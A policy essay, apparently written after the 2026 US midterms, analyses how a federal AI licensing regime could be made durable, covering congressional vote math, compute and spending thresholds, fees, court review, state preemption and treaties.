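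Voters also seem worried about AI more generally. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds expected AI to harm society more than it helped. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found big majorities against local data centres in its own exit polls. But none of these polls shows that voters want the government to approve models in advance, because someone who thinks AI is harmful might instead prefer a ban, higher taxes on AI companies or the right to sue them.

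The campaign groups' results show little about what their money achieved. Leading the Future's candidates won 41 of 48 races, with two still undecided at the time of the count, and Public First's won ten of 17. But many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. The group also spent more than $4.1 million on a Republican senator in South Carolina who lost a seat her party had expected to keep. The Straits Times' *US midterms* puts Elon Musk's spending at over $445 million and the cryptocurrency industry's at $166 million, also with disappointing results.

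Money may be more useful after an election, when a group needs to persuade only enough legislators to block a bill. Even then, it doesn't guarantee that politicians will do what donors want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who later endorsed state AI rules that the group's donors opposed.

### Getting a law past the president

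With 56 senators, Democrats need four Republicans to end debate on a licensing bill. To override a veto by President Trump, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects this to favour light-touch rules. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that at a conference in December, Fiefia and the heads of CCIA and EPIC all doubted that a comprehensive federal law would pass within a year.

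Supporters could attach licensing to the annual defence bill, which Trump might sign to get its other provisions. But in December 2020 he vetoed that year's defence bill, and Congress had to override him.

Any licensing law that passed would be hard to repeal. Democrats alone could lose 15 of their 56 Senate seats and still have the 41 votes to block repeal. Most senators elected in November 2026 will serve until January 2033. Passing the law over a veto would be harder but would protect it better, because at least 67 senators would have voted for it. If 26 of them changed sides or lost their seats, the remaining 41 could still block repeal.

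The president would run the regime from its first day, which is a greater danger than repeal. Democrats would be giving him a power over AI companies that they might not trust him to use, so they would probably ask for detailed duties and court review, or for a start date after he leaves office in January 2029. A late start would give companies two years to campaign for a postponement, as they did in Europe.

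Democrats could instead wait for a president of their own. But they might lose the House in 2028, and the public may have lost interest by then.

### Five to ten licence holders

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, estimate that five to ten American companies are developing the most advanced systems. A licence for these companies would not create a large group of licence holders like Indiana's cosmetologists, who were numerous enough to frighten legislators in any district.

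A small group can organise more easily. Suppose licensing keeps out enough competition to earn eight companies an extra $100 million a year each. Each would pay for its own lobbyists even if the other seven did nothing. But their money would be a poor substitute for votes if the public disliked the regime as much as it dislikes data centres.

The companies also might not want to keep the licence. A barrier to entry benefits them only if newcomers are a real threat, while delays hurt every licence holder. Altman disliked even OpenAI's 12-day wait in the summer. A company with a clear lead might welcome a slow process that holds back its rivals, but it could change its mind as soon as it fell behind.

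Other groups could gain an interest in keeping the licence. Banks and hospitals might refuse to use unlicensed models, as American health insurers refuse to pay unlicensed therapists, and developers would then need the licence to sell to them. If the law required outside audits, auditors might support it more reliably than developers would, because they would lose their business if the requirement ended. But Fiefia has asked how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors, and auditors who defend the requirement may be less willing to fail their clients.

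Users could turn against licensing. In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) argues that doctors, farmers, software developers and many others benefit too much from AI for any administration to restrict its development indefinitely. This is a strong objection to a long pause but a weaker one to a licence that delays each model by a few weeks, since patients have for decades put up with much longer delays for new medicines. Licensing would be hardest to sustain if officials refused a model that hospitals already wanted.

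### Harm that nobody sees

A licensing regime that works would prevent most of the disasters that might remind voters why they need it. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, pointed out that rules against future AI dangers impose burdens immediately without noticeably improving anyone's life. He also thought early warnings about AI-designed diseases had damaged safety campaigners' credibility when later evidence suggested the immediate risk was limited.

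AI models broke into computer systems during testing in 2026, so campaigners can now explain the problem more easily, using real attacks instead of hypothetical ones. But a computer break-in is a familiar kind of harm, and few voters are likely to remember one as they would an air crash. If the next two years pass without a serious incident, legislators may conclude that companies have solved the problem themselves.

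A licensing body could make some of that evidence public by publishing the faults its tests found and what developers changed as a result. Secret reviews, like those under Trump's June order, keep this evidence from the public. Comparison with other countries would help less than it did with medicines, because a dangerous model released abroad could also harm Americans. Thalidomide mostly harmed people in the countries that allowed it, so Americans could see what their regulator had prevented.

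Leicht thought campaigners should have focused on building institutions, which attract less opposition than binding rules. Events since then partly support him, as the US testing centre outlasted Biden's order on reporting test results, but it has a small budget and no power to block a model. His advice is less useful for keeping dangerous products off the market than for retaining experts in government.

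He also predicted that opponents of California's failed 2024 safety bill would return better organised. Leading the Future fits that prediction. But Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, won a seat in Congress in November, so its supporters have also become better organised.

### China as an argument for both sides

Opponents of licensing often cite rivalry with China. Koonin argues that democracies would obey an international agreement on AI while authoritarian states could cheat secretly, so the agreement would hold back only the countries that complied. A purely American licence would have the same weakness because it would not bind Chinese developers. If a Chinese company released a model that seemed better than any American one, legislators would find it hard to defend a review that was delaying a competing American model.

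The same rivalry helped Congress pass a permanent export control law in 2018, and this November it revived support for stricter chip licences. Supporters of AI licensing could appeal to it too, by proposing that developers must show that foreign spies can't steal their model weights to get a licence. Republicans who dislike safety regulation might vote for that.

A coalition held together by fear of China might insist on strong security and lose interest in the licence's other tests. That is a risk because a company could guard its model perfectly and still sell Americans something dangerous.

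### How quickly a compute threshold ages

The FRONTIER Act and Utah's failed bill both use a threshold of 10^26 training operations. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, so a model trained next year may fall below the threshold despite being as capable as one that needed a licence this year. This is policy drift, and it could happen much faster than inflation reduces the real value of a fixed tax.

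Suppose a model with a certain ability takes 10^26 operations to train today. If the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year, training a model with the same ability will take about 3.7 × 10^24 operations after three years, or 1/27 as many. If it falls by a factor of six each year, it will take about 4.6 × 10^23, or 1/216 as many.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
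|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 5.9 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 7.0 × 10^24 |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.1 × 10^23 |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^22 |

The slowest rate, about 1.7 times a year, comes from image classification, an older field. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, noted that the computation needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed had halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold fall each year. Their range was five to fourteen months, or roughly 5.3 to 1.8 times a year.

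These figures are averages over past models. The estimate for language models is based on how well they predict text, so the computation needed for a dangerous skill, such as breaking into computers, may fall faster or slower. Progress could also speed up if AI systems take over more of the research.

Congress could make the threshold fall threefold every year automatically. If the true rate were 1.7-fold a year, the legal threshold after three years would be about five and a half times too low and would catch many weaker models. If the true rate were sixfold, the threshold would be eight times too high and would miss models as capable as those that first worried Congress. An agency could adjust the number as evidence came in, if Congress trusted the agency's leaders not to raise it too far.

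Training computation is becoming a worse guide to capability. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that such models do better with more computing power while answering, which a training threshold doesn't count. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding but was almost certainly trained with well under 10^26 operations.

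Even measuring training computation is difficult. Officials would have to decide whether to count failed training runs, or the computation used to produce synthetic training data. Each unclear rule gives a company a chance to stay just below the licensing threshold.

### Licensing companies by size

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to companies instead of models. Their example is any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the past year or plans to spend that much this year. The rules could then cover everything the company does, including how it protects its secrets and uses models internally. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the rules should be, from simple disclosure to something like nuclear licensing.

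A company's budget is easier for legislators to understand than a training run, and the list of big spenders changes more slowly than the list of leading models. A dollar threshold also becomes outdated, but mostly by covering more companies. A developer that spends $200 million this year and increases its spending by 50% a year will pass $1 billion a year in four years, whether or not its models are dangerous.

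Developers might split their spending among subsidiaries to stay below the $1 billion limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms. But if dangerous abilities become cheap to develop, companies spending well below $1 billion could have them, and the limit would miss those companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this objection, though they think the largest developers would still need special rules.

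A size rule would help licensing last by exempting start-ups, so fewer companies would campaign against it. But a newcomer could grow to $1 billion in annual research spending before applying for a licence, so the rule would give large developers less protection from competitors. That would be better for competition, but large developers would have less commercial reason to defend the regime, which would weaken its support.

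### Whether a lasting licence is worth having

Narayanan and Kapoor object that people with bad intentions would train models without a licence. To catch them, governments would have to watch data centres, and ever smaller ones as training became cheaper. In 2023 they estimated that Falcon, then one of the best open models, could be trained for under $1 million on 384 chips in two months. At 40% of their top speed, those chips would perform about 2.5 × 10^23 operations in that time. Training a model with the table's figure of 4.6 × 10^23 operations would therefore have cost less than $2 million, which many organisations could afford.

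But the most advanced models still cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and the few companies that can afford them are easy to find. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that licensing only the most powerful models might be more practical, though they think it would gain a few years at most. That could still be worthwhile if governments used the time to protect hospitals and power grids. Gaining a few years would be a poor reason to require licences for the same models for 50 years.

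They also warn that licensing would entrench large companies. If thousands of products use one company's model, a single flaw could affect all of them. Licensed companies might also dismiss outside critics as uninformed. A high size threshold would partly address these concerns by exempting small developers, but it wouldn't help a start-up that wants to compete with the leading companies. Officials who talk mainly to eight companies may also adopt those companies' view of the industry.

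*The Closing Window*, a 2026 conference paper, uses some of the same facts to argue for acting sooner. Governments may one day want to restrain AI and find that they can't, because powerful chips have spread, algorithms have improved, or someone has released a catastrophically dangerous model. Nobody can be sure when that point will come, so the paper recommends taking precautions now, while the burden is relatively small.

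The weakness of this argument is that an unknown deadline can justify almost any measure at almost any time. The argument also supports tracking large chip purchases and building government expertise, which would preserve the option of restraint without requiring a licence today. Koonin doubts that even these measures would be enough abroad, because a data centre training a dangerous model looks the same from outside as one forecasting the weather. The problem is easier inside the United States, where inspectors with legal powers can ask what a building is for, and the largest data centres are conspicuous enough for towns to vote on them.

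A lasting licence would also give every future president influence over which AI companies can operate. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* argues against leaving AI policy to the executive branch alone, citing the Defense Department's treatment of Anthropic after the company refused to drop limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. However, the letter that shut down Anthropic's models in June shows that presidents may already have such power under export law, with no public standards. Congress could write a statute to limit that power, but a badly drafted one would add to it.

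### What each design costs if the regime is a mistake

A design that makes a good licensing regime last will usually make a bad one last too. A bad regime might turn out to be stricter than necessary, because the danger was smaller than people feared, or too weak to deal with a real danger.

| Design | If the regime is needlessly strict | If the regime is too weak |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent licence requirement, expiring details | Legislators can relax the details but need 60 Senate votes to end the licence | Each expiry is a chance to tighten the rules or to weaken them further |
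| Fees from developers | Officials' jobs depend on a licence that isn't needed | Officials depend on companies they ought to refuse |
| Court review | Campaigners can sue to delay a relaxation | Companies can sue to delay stricter rules |
| State laws as a floor | Many legislatures have to repeal their own laws | States can add the missing protection |
| Treaty commitments | Other governments have to agree to a change, or the country has to withdraw | Governments may use the treaty as an excuse to do no more |

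Expiring details work only if the law specifies what happens when they expire. If the threshold disappeared, hostile officials could end the regime by doing nothing. If officials lost the power to issue licences, senators who wanted a pause could get one by blocking its renewal, as in the fireworks example. The Sanders and Casar bill would deliberately create a similar situation by pausing development until the new agency existed. Companies would then lobby for the agency, as British scientists did for embryo licensing. A safer choice is to put a simple default in the statute, such as the $1 billion spending rule, that would apply whenever the agency's own threshold had expired.

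Relying on fees is riskier with eight licence holders than with hundreds of drug companies. If the licensing body cost $200 million a year, each company would pay $25 million, and losing one would remove an eighth of the budget. Charging a year in advance and keeping a reserve would help the body survive a dispute with a large payer. But if Congress later decided that licensing was unnecessary, it would find a programme that cost taxpayers almost nothing harder to end than one that appears in every budget.

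Court review can stop officials from delaying a decision forever. Asterisk points to a proposed AI whistleblower law that would let a worker go to federal court if the Labor Department hadn't decided a complaint within 180 days. A licensing law could similarly let ignored applicants ask a judge to order a decision. Members of the public would find it harder to sue over a licence that officials granted too easily, because they would have to show that the model was likely to harm them in particular. Congress could let state attorneys general bring these cases, but most lack the technical staff to judge an AI model. Asterisk suggests a federally funded network to help them, and accepts that spreading power this way could slow a later government with good policies.

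Whether states can enforce their own laws may matter more than any of these choices. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes Representative Lori Trahan's plan for "floor preemption". Under that plan, California and New York could still enforce stricter rules of their own if a president stopped enforcing the federal licence. A federal law that displaced state rules would remove this protection and might leave no effective regulation anywhere, because the president could weaken the licence while the statute still blocked the states.

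However, CCIA argues that conflicting state rules are especially hard on small businesses. If a federal licence replaced those rules, companies would have a strong reason to defend it, since repeal would subject them to state rules again. Under Trahan's plan, they would have less to lose from repeal. Congress could combine the two approaches by blocking state laws only while the federal agency had enough members and staff to do its job. Developers would then want the agency to keep working, though courts would have to decide when it had stopped.

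A treaty would be the hardest to obtain. It needs two-thirds of the Senate, and Congress would probably have to pass a separate law to create the licence. The treaty might not last any longer, because presidents have withdrawn from treaties on their own. George W. Bush left a missile defence treaty with Russia in 2002, and Trump left a treaty on surveillance flights in 2020. Koonin expects countries to abandon an AI agreement when complying becomes expensive, as many did with promises to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Other governments could punish withdrawal by restricting trade in chips or AI services. They would be reluctant to impose those restrictions, or to keep their own promises, if they couldn't tell whether their rivals were complying.
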